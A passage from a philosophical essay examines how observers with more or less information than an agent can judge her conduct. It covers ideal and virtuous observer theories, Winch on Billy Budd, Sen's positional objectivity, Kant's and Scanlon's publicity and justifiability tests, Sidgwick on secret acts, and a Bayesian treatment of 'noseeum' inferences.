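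Another objection is that the standard may identify only what is in a person's own interest. Brandt answers that people choose which moral rules to support as well as what to do, and that we can ask which rules a rational person with a normal concern for others would want in everyone's conscience. He accepts that it may be rational for someone to break a rule that it is rational for him to support. This limits his argument about doubt, because a man may know what he would choose if he were fully informed and still wonder whether that choice would be wrong.

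### Asking what a good person would do

Many virtue ethicists, who explain right action through good character, imagine a good person in the agent's place rather than one watching from outside. Kawall (2002), in *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, takes the standard version of this virtuous-agent account from a 1991 paper by Rosalind Hursthouse. On this account, an act is right if and only if a virtuous agent would do it in the circumstances. This seems to handle private information well. The doctor on the ward was right to give the second drug if a good doctor who saw that reading would have given it, whatever the chart showed.

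Kawall's first objection is that good people can lack information. Following Robert Louden, he supposes that Oedipus is a virtuous man who sleeps with his wife, not knowing that she is his mother. Since a virtuous agent has done this in exactly these circumstances, the account implies that the act was right, which Kawall finds very hard to believe.

Good people can also be in no condition to act well. Suppose someone gives a saint a large dose of a hallucinogen, and the saint, out of benevolence, throws a child from a tall building to encourage the child to fly. If the right act is whatever a good person would do in the same situation, and this is what saints do on the drug, then it is right for anyone on the drug to do the same.

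In Kawall's third case, a drug addict takes a dose that would incapacitate any virtuous person, but he has built up such a tolerance that he barely notices it. He passes a burning house, sees a child he can easily save, and saves the child. Assuming that no virtuous person has his tolerance, none could do this after such a dose, so the rescue cannot count as right under the account.

Hursthouse had suggested that no act is right in circumstances that a virtuous agent could not have got herself into. Kawall replies that a virtuous agent could end up in such circumstances through no fault of her own, for example if a dinner companion drugged her drink. In 1999 Hursthouse revised the account to say that an act is right if a virtuous agent would *characteristically* do it, that is, do it while acting in character. This helps with the drugged saint, who is plainly acting out of character. But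 a virtuous person who staggered into the burning house on the same dose would also be acting out of character, so the addict's rescue still doesn't count as right. The revision doesn't help with Oedipus either, because he acts in character throughout.

The case of the addict is the easiest of the three for Hursthouse to answer. Kawall counts the addict's dose among the circumstances but leaves out the addict's tolerance. A person of good character with the same dose and the same tolerance would walk in and fetch the child.

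In Michael Slote's variant, whether an act is right depends on the motive it expresses. Slote points out that a benevolent person can still refuse to help someone, and that the person's benevolence doesn't make the refusal admirable. Kawall objects that almost any well-meant blunder would then count as right. His example is a kind but temporarily confused doctor who skilfully performs a dangerous operation that the patient didn't need. Kawall would excuse the doctor but not call the operation right.

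Kawall proposes that an act is right for an agent if and only if an unimpaired, fully informed and virtuous observer would deem it right. This observer knows who Oedipus's mother is, has not taken the saint's drug, and can approve of the addict's rescue without being able to carry it out. An unimpaired observer also has time to think, has no personal stake and is free from coercion, since we would learn little from a judge who believed that ten thousand people would die if she gave the wrong verdict. A fully informed observer has true beliefs about everything relevant, and a fact is relevant if believing it would affect an ideal observer's reaction.

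Requiring the observer to be virtuous is meant to fix a weakness in Firth's definition. Kawall points out that someone could be omniscient, vividly aware of everything and impartial, and still be mildly sadistic, since a normal human being may well be a little malicious. We would have no reason to let such a person's reactions settle what is right, but Kawall thinks we do have reason to defer to someone who is compassionate and honest and knows more than we do.

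### Was Oedipus merely unlucky?

A defender of the virtuous-agent account can reply that Oedipus acted rightly and had terrible luck. He meant only to sleep with his wife, and he had no reason to think she was also his mother. His anguish afterwards doesn't show that he thinks he chose badly, since a careful driver who kills a child may feel something similar for the rest of her life.

Kawall answers that people can do wrong by accident. If you give someone an arsenic pill that you justifiably believe is aspirin, you may not be to blame, but he thinks you have certainly not done the right thing. He adds that a virtuous person who looks back with better information can conclude that she did wrong, even though she was justified at the time.

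Hindsight doesn't always support him. At the debriefing after the mine flood, it still seemed natural to say that the person in charge ought to have blocked neither shaft. The difference may be that she knew she was ignorant and chose an option that allowed for it, while Oedipus and the person with the pill thought they knew what they were doing. People call what those two did a mistake, and easily go from there to calling it wrong. But someone who misidentifies the owner of a pill bottle may still be right about what to do with an aspirin.

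Oedipus is also less innocent than Kawall needs him to be. In Sophocles' play, a drunk tells him that he is not his father's son. When he asks the oracle at Delphi about this, it tells him only that he will kill his father and marry his mother. After that warning, he might reasonably have enquired further before marrying a widowed queen. The pill example is a cleaner test, but an objectivist will side with Kawall about it and a perspectivist with the defender, so neither example gives either side an independent reason to change its mind.

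### How much should the observer know?

Anyone who appeals to an observer has to decide whether that observer knows less than the agent, just as much, or more. Each choice causes a different problem.

An observer who knows less than the agent gets cases wrong. The doctor's colleagues would have condemned the second drug just as firmly if they had been perfectly kind, calm and impartial, because they still wouldn't have known the patient's blood pressure. No ideal observer theorist would choose such a judge, but real observers often know less than the agent.

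If the observer instead knows exactly what the agent knew, he can add only impartiality and a clear head. These are valuable because people with all the relevant evidence still favour themselves. A surgeon paid by the operation may sincerely read a borderline scan as a reason to operate where an unpaid observer may not. Smith valued the impartial spectator largely for correcting this kind of self-love. But on this version of the definition, what the surgeon ought to do depends on what her evidence supports when she weighs everyone's interests fairly. Perspectivists who go by the agent's evidence already say this without appealing to an observer.

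The case of the drugged saint also shows that "what the agent knew" is hard to specify. If the observer sees the world as the saint does and believes that children can fly, he may approve of the throw. If he knows that the saint is hallucinating, he knows something that the saint doesn't.

Firth and Kawall both choose an observer who can know more than the agent, and who may judge by facts the agent could not use. For example, B might be the cure in Jill's case, though she has not yet run any test. An observer who knows this can see that A will leave John worse off than B would. If the observer therefore disapproves of A, the theory implies that it is wrong for Jill to give A, even though it is the only drug that any sensible doctor in her position would give.

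Kawall replies to this in a later article, *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), by distinguishing acts that are right from acts that are morally justified for a particular person, given her unavoidable ignorance. An omniscient observer knows both what the cure is and that Jill doesn't know it, and can approve of A as justified for her. Praise and blame would then depend on whether an act was justified. But to work out what is justified for Jill, the observer has to set aside the fact that B is the cure and judge by Jill's evidence, just as an observer who knew only what Jill knows would. Jill, like Tom the security guard, would also be left with two answers when she needs one.

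Perhaps a virtuous observer would deem A right. Such a person would hardly want Jill to gamble with John's life, and might think the right thing is whatever a careful doctor would do in her position. But an observer who makes this allowance for Jill should also make it for Oedipus, and then Kawall loses the verdict he began with. Being "unimpaired, fully informed and virtuous" doesn't determine whether the observer makes the allowance. Knowing every fact doesn't settle which facts should count for or against a person who didn't know them, and that is what objectivists and perspectivists disagree about.

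Theories of what is good for a person face a similar problem. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, examines Peter Railton's proposal that something is good for me if my fully informed self, considering my situation, would want me to want it. Shemmer argues that my informed self could not want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, so what it could reasonably want for me is limited by what it could reliably convey to me. On this view, a fully informed adviser who cannot reach Jill should want her to give A. The adviser's extra knowledge makes a difference only if Jill could receive it, which is close to what Kiesewetter says about the colleague who is out of earshot.

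### Approving for a reason

Jonathan Harrison raised an objection in 1971 that applies however much the observer knows. Suppose an ideal observer disapproved of something we had always thought right, and we had made no mistake about the facts. Harrison doubted that we would just give in. We would want someone to show us that the observer was right to disapprove. If the observer disapproves for a reason, such as the act's cruelty, then the cruelty seems to have already made the act wrong, and the observer has only noticed it. If the observer has no reason, it is hard to see why anyone should care about the disapproval.

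We want a well-informed doctor to examine us because there is an illness to find. If the ideal observer's reaction creates the moral fact instead of finding it, it is odd to require the observer to know so much, and the theorist has to explain why an informed reaction should be the one that creates the fact. Ben-Moshe calls this the challenge of showing that the idealisation is not ad hoc.

Kawall accepts that his virtuous ideal observer needs some basis for her approval. If she asked what a virtuous ideal observer would approve of, she would be asking about herself, and if she consulted a utilitarian handbook, the handbook would determine what is right, not her approval. He answers that her virtues already make her care about certain things. An honest person cares about the truth and a compassionate person cares about suffering, and neither needs a theory of right action to care, just as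 people with good eyesight don't need a theory of vision to see.

This explains how the observer reaches a verdict, but it only partly answers Harrison. A compassionate person objects to torture because it hurts the victim, and the pain seems to be a good reason to object whether or not a compassionate person is watching. Kawall borrows Gary Watson's view that suffering matters morally because concern for it is part of a virtue. Many people will think this gets the explanation backwards. Kawall also needs to explain which traits are virtues without mentioning right action. He offers Aristotle's view that they are the traits a person needs to flourish, but notes that he has argued elsewhere that this view is untenable.

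Ben-Moshe accepts part of the objection. He agrees that the theory presupposes that moral judgment should be impartial, but thinks nearly everyone already grants this. Even a slaveholder expects a fair hearing in a dispute with another slaveholder. People need experience and sympathy to take a wider view of who is entitled to one. This reply makes the choice of an impartial judge look less arbitrary, but the theory still relies on at least one moral commitment that the spectator's approval did not create.

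### Knowing what an omniscient judge would think

Ordinary people are not omniscient, so it is unclear how they could learn what an ideal observer approves of, a worry Geoffrey Sayre-McCord raises in a discussion of David Hume. We cannot take up the ideal observer's position or anticipate the reactions of someone who considers every subtle and distant effect of a person's character. People who sincerely tried would reach different conclusions and have no common standard for settling their disagreements.

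Kawall's 2006 article defends ideal observer theories against this objection. He says a zoologist can predict how a bat will react without navigating by echoes. An ideal observer theory likewise doesn't require anyone to imagine being omniscient. It describes what rightness is, and people may look for it by whatever methods work, such as talking to others who can spot their prejudices or asking somebody wise for advice. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child acts rightly without thinking about ideal observers.

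Kawall sees no reason to worry that an ideal observer might judge a white lie by the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He compares this to the philosopher's evil demon, a bare possibility that gives nobody a reason to doubt what they know. He points to Dorothy Day, who helped found the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. She was virtuous and well informed about poverty, and she never treated the motion of comets as morally relevant. If good people who know a lot care about suffering and injustice, we can reasonably expect that a good person who knew everything would too.

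This is a fair answer to the worry that an ideal observer's values would be alien to us, but it works less well for private information. The doctor's colleagues may be quite sure, correctly, that an ideal observer would want the patient treated safely. They would still guess the wrong verdict on the injection, because the observer knows the gauge reading and they don't. They could not have learned the reading from Dorothy Day's example. Kawall concedes that we may be unable to learn some relevant facts, including an agent's true motives, and mentions the actions of an extremely good liar. He blames human limitations for this, not the theory, and expects such cases to be uncommon.

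He also argues that the alternative Sayre-McCord finds in Hume is no easier to apply. On that view, we should judge people from a "general point of view", by how their characters tend to affect those close to them. But this requires us to know their real characters and motives. If we go by appearances, we will approve of selfish people who seem kind.

### Does full information carry authority?

Even if we could find out what a fully informed person would want, we might not have to care. Philosophers have examined this question most closely when discussing what is good for an individual. On a full-information account, my good is roughly what I would want for myself if I knew everything about the lives open to me. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with examples that make this account attractive. A thirsty man stops wanting to drink from a glass when he learns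 that it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In each case the information seems to have improved the person's desires. Loeb nevertheless argues against theories built on such examples.

Someone who learns that a glass contains poison changes one belief and otherwise stays the same. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) asks what it would take to know everything about all of one's possible lives, from what she calls a "birds-eye point of view". Norlin (1995) distinguishes two arguments in his review of her article.

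Rosati first argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. For example, a woman who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to understand fully how this feels to them. Her informed self would need that empathy, and might then want her to stop. But that wish may matter no more to her than the cravings of an imaginary self who loves chocolate would matter to someone who hates it.

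Rosati also argues that nobody could have all this information. Someone who chooses between a life of close attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. Appreciating either life from the inside requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no settled personality from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

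David Sobel also argues against these accounts. Murphy (1999) quotes him as saying that the limitations they remove play a fundamental role in shaping how we value things at all. Murphy himself would drop the appeal to ideal information and go back to what people actually desire. Beaulieu (1997) defends that appeal against Rosati, arguing that a person's motives include her ideals about what sort of person to be. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her informed self's advice may matter to her after all.

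Rosati's argument about caring is less damaging to a theory of right action than to a theory of what is good for a person. Plausibly, nothing can be good for me if I wouldn't care about it however I thought about it. But a cruel man's indifference to what a compassionate observer thinks doesn't make his cruelty any less wrong. Rosati's argument about coherence is stronger against Firth. Her adviser has to appreciate the possible lives of one person, while his omnipercipient observer has to appreciate everyone's, including lives that only the cruel or the obtuse could know from the inside, and then react as a single normal human being.

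Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to knowing everything there is to know. A theory could instead ask what a person would want if she knew all that she was capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. A theory of right action could similarly limit its observer to what the agent could have found out. The verdict on Oedipus would then depend on whether he could have found out before his marriage who his mother was. In the play, one old shepherd knew where Oedipus had come from, but Oedipus did not send for him until years after the marriage.

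## If the agent disclosed everything, would observers have to agree?

Suppose the doctor on the ward tells her colleagues everything she knew that night, and they believe her. Most will probably agree that she chose the right drug. But people who know the same facts can still disagree about conduct. The philosopher Peter Winch argued in 1965 that sometimes neither side of such a disagreement is mistaken.

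Winch takes his example in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgments" from Herman Melville's short novel *Billy Budd*. In 1797, soon after two mutinies in the British navy, the master-at-arms of a warship falsely accuses a popular young sailor, Billy Budd, of inciting the crew to mutiny. Billy has a stammer and cannot answer. He lashes out and kills his accuser in front of the captain, Edward Vere. Vere thinks Billy is "innocent before God", but wartime naval law punishes such a blow with death, and Vere persuades a hastily assembled court of officers to have him hanged.

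Winch imagined himself in Vere's place and found that it would have been morally impossible for him to condemn Billy. Yet he also thought that Vere had acted rightly, given who Vere was. Private information cannot explain the difference, because the novel's readers witness the blow and hear Vere's reasons at length. Vaughan (2025), in *Moral Particulars in Literature*, stresses that Winch doesn't appeal to anything Vere had overlooked. Both men take the law and Billy's innocence seriously.

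Winch was attacking universalizability, a principle stated by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Under this principle, if I judge that an act is right for me, I must judge it right for anyone whose nature and circumstances are similar in the ways that matter. Winch made an exception for some of the judgments people make when deciding what they themselves must do. He thought that deciding is partly a matter of finding out something about oneself. Vere finds out that he cannot set aside the law he has sworn to uphold, while Winch finds out that he cannot send an innocent man to his death. Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, quotes Winch denying that believing an act to be right makes it right.

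If Winch is correct, an observer who knows everything can approve of what Vere did and also think that he himself would have been wrong to do it. "I could never have done that" often sounds like a criticism, but Winch could say it of Vere without criticising him. An observer who judges conduct by asking whether he would have done the same may therefore condemn an act that he would call right on reflection.

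### Looking for a relevant difference

A Kantian will say that the two verdicts contradict each other, so at least one of them is wrong. As Vaughan points out, Vere seems to agree with the Kantian. He tells the officers that they owe their allegiance to the King and not to Nature, which would be true of anyone in their uniform, rather than arguing that hanging Billy is right for him in particular. Winch can answer that Vere was right about what he himself had to do and mistaken in extending it to everyone else, but this makes Vere a weaker example for Winch's view than he first appears.

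Perhaps Vere was wrong. In the novel, the ship's surgeon thinks they should lock Billy up and refer the case to the admiral, and he wonders whether the captain has become unhinged. Cowley's *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) notes that many moral realists would expect one of the two men to have misperceived the situation. Cowley thinks nobody has refuted Winch's argument. Someone who condemns Vere can reply that he should have followed the surgeon's plan, but Winch's defenders could change the story so that no admiral was within reach.

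Other universalists accept both verdicts and look for a difference between the two men that would justify them. Bessemans (2012), in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, agrees with Winch that the agent's character matters but thinks Winch's position is inconsistent. If character matters, we can include it in the description of the case. Anyone in Vere's position with his character and commitments ought to condemn Billy, and this rule doesn't apply to Winch. Sidgwick's principle leaves room for such a rule, since it mentions the agent's nature as well as his circumstances.

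This saves the principle but may make it useless. If any trait that leads two people to different verdicts counts as a relevant difference, no two verdicts could conflict with the principle. A judge who always ruled against foreigners could say that anyone of his temperament should do the same. The universalist therefore has to say which differences count without first looking at the verdicts. Being unable to swim clearly counts, since no one who can't swim has a duty to swim out to a drowning child. Winch's inability is harder to classify because it comes from what he cares about, and he could have hanged Billy if innocence had mattered less to him.

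Winch's defenders also have to explain why finding it impossible to condemn an innocent man can affect what someone ought to do, but finding it impossible to acquit a foreigner can't do the same for a judge who dislikes foreigners. The natural explanation is that innocence matters in a trial and nationality doesn't. But that is true for every judge, so Winch's exception seems to rest on a moral claim that applies to everyone. Zaibert (2021), in *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking*, similarly thinks the principle that we should treat like cases alike survives the challenge in a sense, but not without qualification.

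In *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003), Lilian Alweiss argues that people face moral dilemmas only when theory fails to give them an answer, so Winch's examples, including Vere's case, cannot show that moral theory has no use. She takes Vere's conflict to be between a moral duty and a political one. Lynette Reid, who builds on Winch's work, replies to her in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere* (2019), and describes Vere's choice as Winch's example of a contradiction between the inner and the outer. If Alweiss is right, fully informed observers could agree about what Billy deserves and still disagree about what a captain owes the state.

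### Objective from a position

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls a judgment positionally objective when it depends on where the observer is but not on who the observer is. His example in the lecture *Objectivity and Position* (1992) is that the moon looks small from the Earth. Anyone standing in the same place can confirm this, and it is consistent with the moon looking big to Neil Armstrong when he walked on it. To get beyond such a judgment, people have to combine observations from several positions, and Sen calls the result trans-positional. On Sen's account, people construct even a "view from nowhere" from views they have had from somewhere.

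A position can include more than a location. Sen imagines a terrified man who mistakes a rolled umbrella in someone's hands for a gun. If his terror is part of his position, other people can understand why the umbrella looked like a gun to him, and his observation is objective from that position. His observation isn't objective if his position is only that of someone looking at an umbrella in good light. Sen warns that if we add enough of a person's peculiarities to his position, anything he observes becomes positionally objective. The universalist had the same difficulty with Vere's character.

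Sen's example of a society that reserves certain skilled jobs for men suggests where to stop. Many people there may believe that women are worse at those jobs. They can't defend the belief just by saying they live there, because someone else could live there and think otherwise. Similarly, Vere's verdict isn't objective from the position of a wartime captain unless other captains who knew what he knew would reach it too. The surgeon's doubts, which some of the other officers share, make that uncertain.

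Sen also uses the idea to defend consequentialism, the view that an act's outcomes determine whether it is right. Critics say that murdering someone is worse than failing to stop someone else from committing a murder, although each outcome contains one victim and one murderer. Sen replies that the murderer need not view the outcome as other people do. Othello, for example, cannot view Desdemona's death as a bystander might, because he strangled her.

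Thomas agrees that Othello's position matters but thinks Sen counts the same evil twice. According to Thomas, a person's reasons for acting vary with position, but Desdemona's death is no worse when Othello considers it than when anyone else does. Everyone can recognise how bad it would be to hang Billy, but only the person who would have to give the order has a special reason not to. Thomas cites the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me".

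Thomas separates values from reasons by asking whether a judgment stays the same from one person's point of view to another's. The judgment that an act is cruel stays the same, but "I must not be the one to do this" doesn't, since it concerns only the person who would do the act. Still, this reason belongs to the role of doing the deed, so anyone in that role would have it. Thomas denies that Vere's character determines Vere's reasons, partly because people could then use their own character as an excuse.

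Thomas also rejects the philosopher David Wiggins's explanation that Vere and Winch recognise the same values but weigh them differently. He objects that there could still be one best way of weighing them, in which case at least one of the two would have weighed them badly.

Thomas's own account explains why an agent and a spectator who know the same things may have different reasons. It doesn't explain the disagreement that interested Winch, who had imagined himself as the captain. Two men who would both have to give the order have the same role, so on Thomas's account they have the same reasons. Thomas says he is adapting the example for his own purposes, and his version omits the difference in character that Winch relied on.

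The account still matters in practice, because the nurse who watched Jill choose a drug would have to consider what she had reason to do as a doctor, as well as what she knew. Unlike a passer-by, a doctor has promised to look after her patient. Once Jill has told him everything, the nurse can work this out without pretending to be Jill, and other people can check his reasoning.

### Plans that an agent could not announce

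Thomas requires every reason, whatever position it belongs to, to be acceptable from an impartial standpoint. Some philosophers use a similar requirement to test conduct. They say an act is wrong if the agent could not tell other people what she was doing, or could not justify it to them if she did.

Immanuel Kant proposed such a test in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, an act that affects other people's rights is wrong if the agent could not make public its maxim, the principle on which she acts. Kant reasoned that if announcing a plan would make everybody resist it, the plan must threaten everybody with injustice. An agent can apply the test in her head, without announcing anything.

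In one example, Kant asks whether a large state that is cut in two by a smaller one may conquer that neighbour to join up its territory. If the large state announced such a policy, other small states would form an alliance or rival powers would intervene, and the plan would fail. Kant concludes that the plan is unjust.

Kant admits that passing the test doesn't show that a maxim is just, because someone with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide what he is doing. According to the Greek historian Thucydides, Athenian envoys told the leaders of the island of Melos in 416 BC that the strong do what they can. When the Melians refused to submit, the Athenians besieged them, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. The Athenians had disclosed their intentions and reasons, but the Melians were still right to call their conduct unjust.

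Kant also suggests a positive test. If a maxim needs publicity to succeed, it is consistent with justice, because a plan that depends on the public's cooperation must suit the public's aims. This seems too optimistic. A campaign to boycott the shops of a hated minority also needs publicity, and it may suit the aims of most of the public.

Even the negative test rules out some acts that aren't wrong. Kant used it against all rebellion, arguing that rebels have to conceal their intentions while a ruler can openly threaten to execute them. But a family that hides a refugee from a murderous police force must also keep it secret, and they need secrecy only because the police would come if they knew.

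Kant's defenders can reply that the test applies to principles, not particular facts. The family cannot publish the refugee's whereabouts, but they could publish the principle that people may shelter the innocent from murderers. Ordinary secrets often work this way. An examiner, for example, hides the questions and tells every student that she is doing so. This reply is sensible, but the police would resist the family's principle as well as their plan. To get the right result, we have to ignore the police's objections, and Kant's test includes no rule for deciding whose objections we may ignore.

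### Justifying an act to the people it affects

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to decide this. Sen describes an early version of Scanlon's theory, and the fullest statement is in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Roughly, an act is wrong if every set of principles that allows it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The people whose agreement matters are informed and uncoerced, and they are looking for principles that others with the same aim could accept. The police might well reject a principle that lets people shelter refugees, but they could not reasonably do so, because without it the refugee would be killed, while under it the police would lose only the chance to kill him.

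The test depends on how serious each person's objection is, not on how many people agree. In one of Scanlon's examples, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. He is receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If they told the viewers everything and held a vote, millions might vote to keep watching. Scanlon thinks they must free Jones anyway, because his objection to a principle that leaves him in agony is far more serious than any single viewer's objection to missing part of a match.

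The victim's actual agreement doesn't settle the matter either. Billy's last words are "God bless Captain Vere!", but a frightened, generous or deferential person can accept treatment that he could reasonably have refused.

Scanlon's theory makes private information less of an obstacle to agreeing on a principle. The doctor's colleagues can agree, without having seen any reading, that a doctor should use the second drug if the patient's blood pressure is dangerously low, because no patient could reasonably object to that. They need her information only to find out whether she was following the principle.

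Critics of Scanlon say, much as Harrison did about the ideal observer, that leaving Jones in agony is wrong because of the agony, and that his right to object adds nothing. Scanlon can reply that pain gives Jones a reason to object, but that leaving him in pain is wrong only if his objection outweighs other people's objections to freeing him. To decide whether it does, an observer has to compare burdens and judge which objections are reasonable. People who know all the facts may still judge these differently, so even this test doesn't guarantee agreement.

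### Right only while it stays secret

Sidgwick, whose principle Winch attacked, also denied that an act must withstand publicity to be right. As a utilitarian, he thought people ought to do whatever produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he observed that an act may sometimes do more good than harm only if few people know about it. It would then be right to do the act secretly but wrong to do it openly.

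Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will spend the friend's savings on a marble monument. Nobody else hears the promise. After the funeral he gives the money to a children's hospital, where it does 10 units more good than the monument would have. If the story got out, people would lose faith in deathbed promises, which would do 200 units of harm. The expected benefit of the gift is therefore 10 units minus 200 times the chance of discovery, so the gift is worth making only if that chance is below 5 per cent.

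On this view, the gift is right partly because observers don't know about it. But the man could tell one discreet utilitarian everything, and she would agree that he had acted rightly. So would an ideal observer with utilitarian sympathies, who would keep the secret. Telling them would not make the gift wrong, though telling the public would. So requiring that a fully informed person could approve of an act is weaker than Kant's requirement that its maxim could be public.

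Sidgwick saw that utilitarians could not safely advertise this conclusion. If everyone believed that secrecy could make an act right, many people would misuse the excuse, so he thought this opinion should itself be kept comparatively secret. He added that the paradox would disappear in a society made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), criticized what he called "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Under this arrangement, a small class understands the real justification for morality and manages everyone else by encouraging useful beliefs. Williams thought this was objectionable in itself, and that we should hope for a society whose ethical practices don't depend on its members misunderstanding how they work. He also doubted that one person could play both parts, because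 someone who keeps promises sincerely cannot easily regard his own sincerity as a device for producing happiness.

Vere runs his ship in much this way. He tells his officers that the crew would mistake mercy for fear. He says that the officers' position forbids them to explain their reasons, and that years of arbitrary discipline have left the men unable to follow an explanation. Billy dies partly because his captain will not reason openly with the people he commands. If Vere is right about the crew, a utilitarian may have to treat their misunderstanding as a given. Williams's criticism helps explain why that seems inadequate, since the navy's own discipline had made the men this way.

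Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They accept that his conclusion sounds repellent, but argue that a utilitarian can explain why. It is usually good for people to disapprove of secret exceptions, so we may do well to condemn an act that was right. This position is consistent, and it means that observers' disapproval, even when useful and well informed, would not show that the act was wrong.

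Williams's objection is more convincing against a governing class than against the man with his friend's savings. He isn't managing anyone's beliefs about morality, and a utilitarian will not change her mind about one gift because a whole society of such people would be unpleasant. But on Scanlon's view, the dying friend relied on the promise and could reasonably reject a principle that lets people break such promises whenever they expect to get away with it. Whether this settles the case depends on whether the friend's objection can outweigh the good that the money does for the children. Utilitarians and their opponents already disagreed about that, and an appeal to publicity cannot resolve their disagreement.

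### How much a need for secrecy proves

An act that survives disclosure can still be wrong, as the Athenians at Melos show. An act can also be right even though announcing it to everyone would defeat it, as in the case of the family with the refugee. A more plausible requirement is that a right act must rest on a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and Scanlon thinks that meeting this requirement is also enough to make an act right. But an observer cannot apply that standard just by collecting reactions, because he first has to decide which ones are reasonable.

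For observers, then, disclosure mostly provides evidence, and its value depends on who hears it. Approval from people who share the agent's prejudices is worth little, as Smith's example of infanticide in Greece suggests. Approval from the people an act harms is worth more, provided that they are free to object. An observer who discovers that someone concealed her conduct should also ask whom she was hiding it from. The family was hiding its conduct from murderers, whereas a surgeon who hides from his patient that he is paid by the operation is avoiding a reasonable question.

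An agent can use the same evidence before she acts, when nobody else has her information. The surgeon can imagine explaining to his patient what the scan shows and what he stands to earn. If he wants to leave out the money, he has a reason to look at the scan again.

The man with his friend's savings has a harder time checking his own judgment. His case for the gift depends on the chance of discovery being below 5 per cent, and he estimates that chance alone, after he has begun to want to break his promise. Asking many people for a second opinion would make discovery more likely.

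## When may an observer who sees no good reason conclude that there was none?

In the eighteenth chapter of the Qur'an, Moses asks to travel with and learn from a servant of God, whom commentators call Khidr. Khidr warns him that nobody can be patient about things they don't understand, but Moses promises to be patient. Khidr then makes a hole in a boat they board, kills a boy they meet, and, in a town where nobody will feed them, repairs a wall that is about to collapse. A classical gloss in Hadith Unlocked's *18. Sūrat al-Kahf* gives the wall's height as a hundred cubits. Moses objects each time, though about the wall he says only that Khidr could have charged for the work.

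Before parting from him, Khidr explains his actions. The boat belonged to poor people, and a king was seizing every sound boat, so the damage saved it for them. The boy would have burdened his believing parents with wickedness and disbelief, and God meant to give them a better child. The treasure under the wall belonged to two orphans, who could dig it up when they were grown.

Commentators have limited the lesson, which a careless reader could take to mean that believers should put up with any crime by a man who seems holy. In *Surah Al-Kahf (The Cave)*, Quran.is prints a commentary under a heading that forbids scholars of Islamic law to patiently accept what is contrary to that law. The translator Abdullah Yusuf Ali, whose note appears on the website Alim, observes that Khidr does not blame Moses, since people can only follow their "own imperfect lights". Khidr also has authority that nobody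 else can show. In the translation on Quran.is, God himself says that he taught Khidr, and Khidr says at the end that he did not act "of my own accord".

Moses saw no good reason for what Khidr did and inferred that there was none. This inference is common and often good. How good it is depends largely on whether the observer would have seen a good reason if there had been one.

### How much an observer learns from seeing nothing

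Suppose an observer comes across 100 acts that look wrong, and 30 of them are unjustified. Before she looks for reasons, the probability that a given act is unjustified is 0.3. Let d be the probability that she would see a justification if there were one.

Suppose 70 of 100 acts are justified, and d is the share of justified acts for which an observer sees the reason. If d is 0.9, she sees the reason for 63 of the 70. She sees no reason for the other 7 or for the 30 unjustified acts, so 30 of the 37 acts that puzzle her, or about 81%, are unjustified. If d is 0.1, she sees the reason for only 7 acts, and 30 of the remaining 93, or about 32%, are unjustified. That is barely more than the 30% she would have assumed before looking for a reason.

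Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result:

Probability that the act was unjustified, if she sees no reason = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − d))

| Chance of seeing a reason if there is one (d) | Acts out of 100 that still puzzle her | Probability that a puzzling act is unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 0.32 |

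With this starting point, a puzzling act is more likely than not to be unjustified only if d is above about 0.57. For the observer to be 95 per cent sure that the act is unjustified, d must be nearly 0.98.

The formula assumes that the observer never sees a justification where there isn't one, but loyal friends often do. If a friend could think of a reason that seems good to him for nine in ten of someone's unjustified acts and nine in ten of the justified ones, his failure to think of one would be no evidence that an act was unjustified.

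### The fawn and the needle

Philosophers of religion have worked out this inference in most detail, because an argument against God's existence depends on it. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would presumably permit terrible suffering only for a good reason, such as a greater good that couldn't exist without it. In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. Other writers discuss a man's rape and murder of a five-year-old girl. People who think hard about these cases cannot find any good that would justify God in permitting them. Rowe inferred that there was none, and therefore that there is no God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* says philosophers call this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect usually too small to see.

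Stephen Wykstra answered Rowe in 1984 with a condition on when someone may say "it appears that there is no reason". In an example from the encyclopedia, a doctor drops a needle, picks it up, looks at it and says it is free of bacteria. He isn't entitled to say so, because a contaminated needle would have looked the same. On a simple version of the condition, you may reasonably base a belief on evidence only if you can reasonably think that the evidence would probably have been different if the belief were false. Wykstra thinks Rowe fails this test, because if God had a reason for letting the fawn burn, we would be no more able to see it than a baby is to understand its parents' plans.

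A later version of the condition requires the chance of having this evidence if the belief is false to be below one half, so in the example above d must be more than 0.5. This is only a minimum, since an observer with a d of 0.55 would satisfy the condition but there would still be a 51 per cent chance that the puzzling act was justified.

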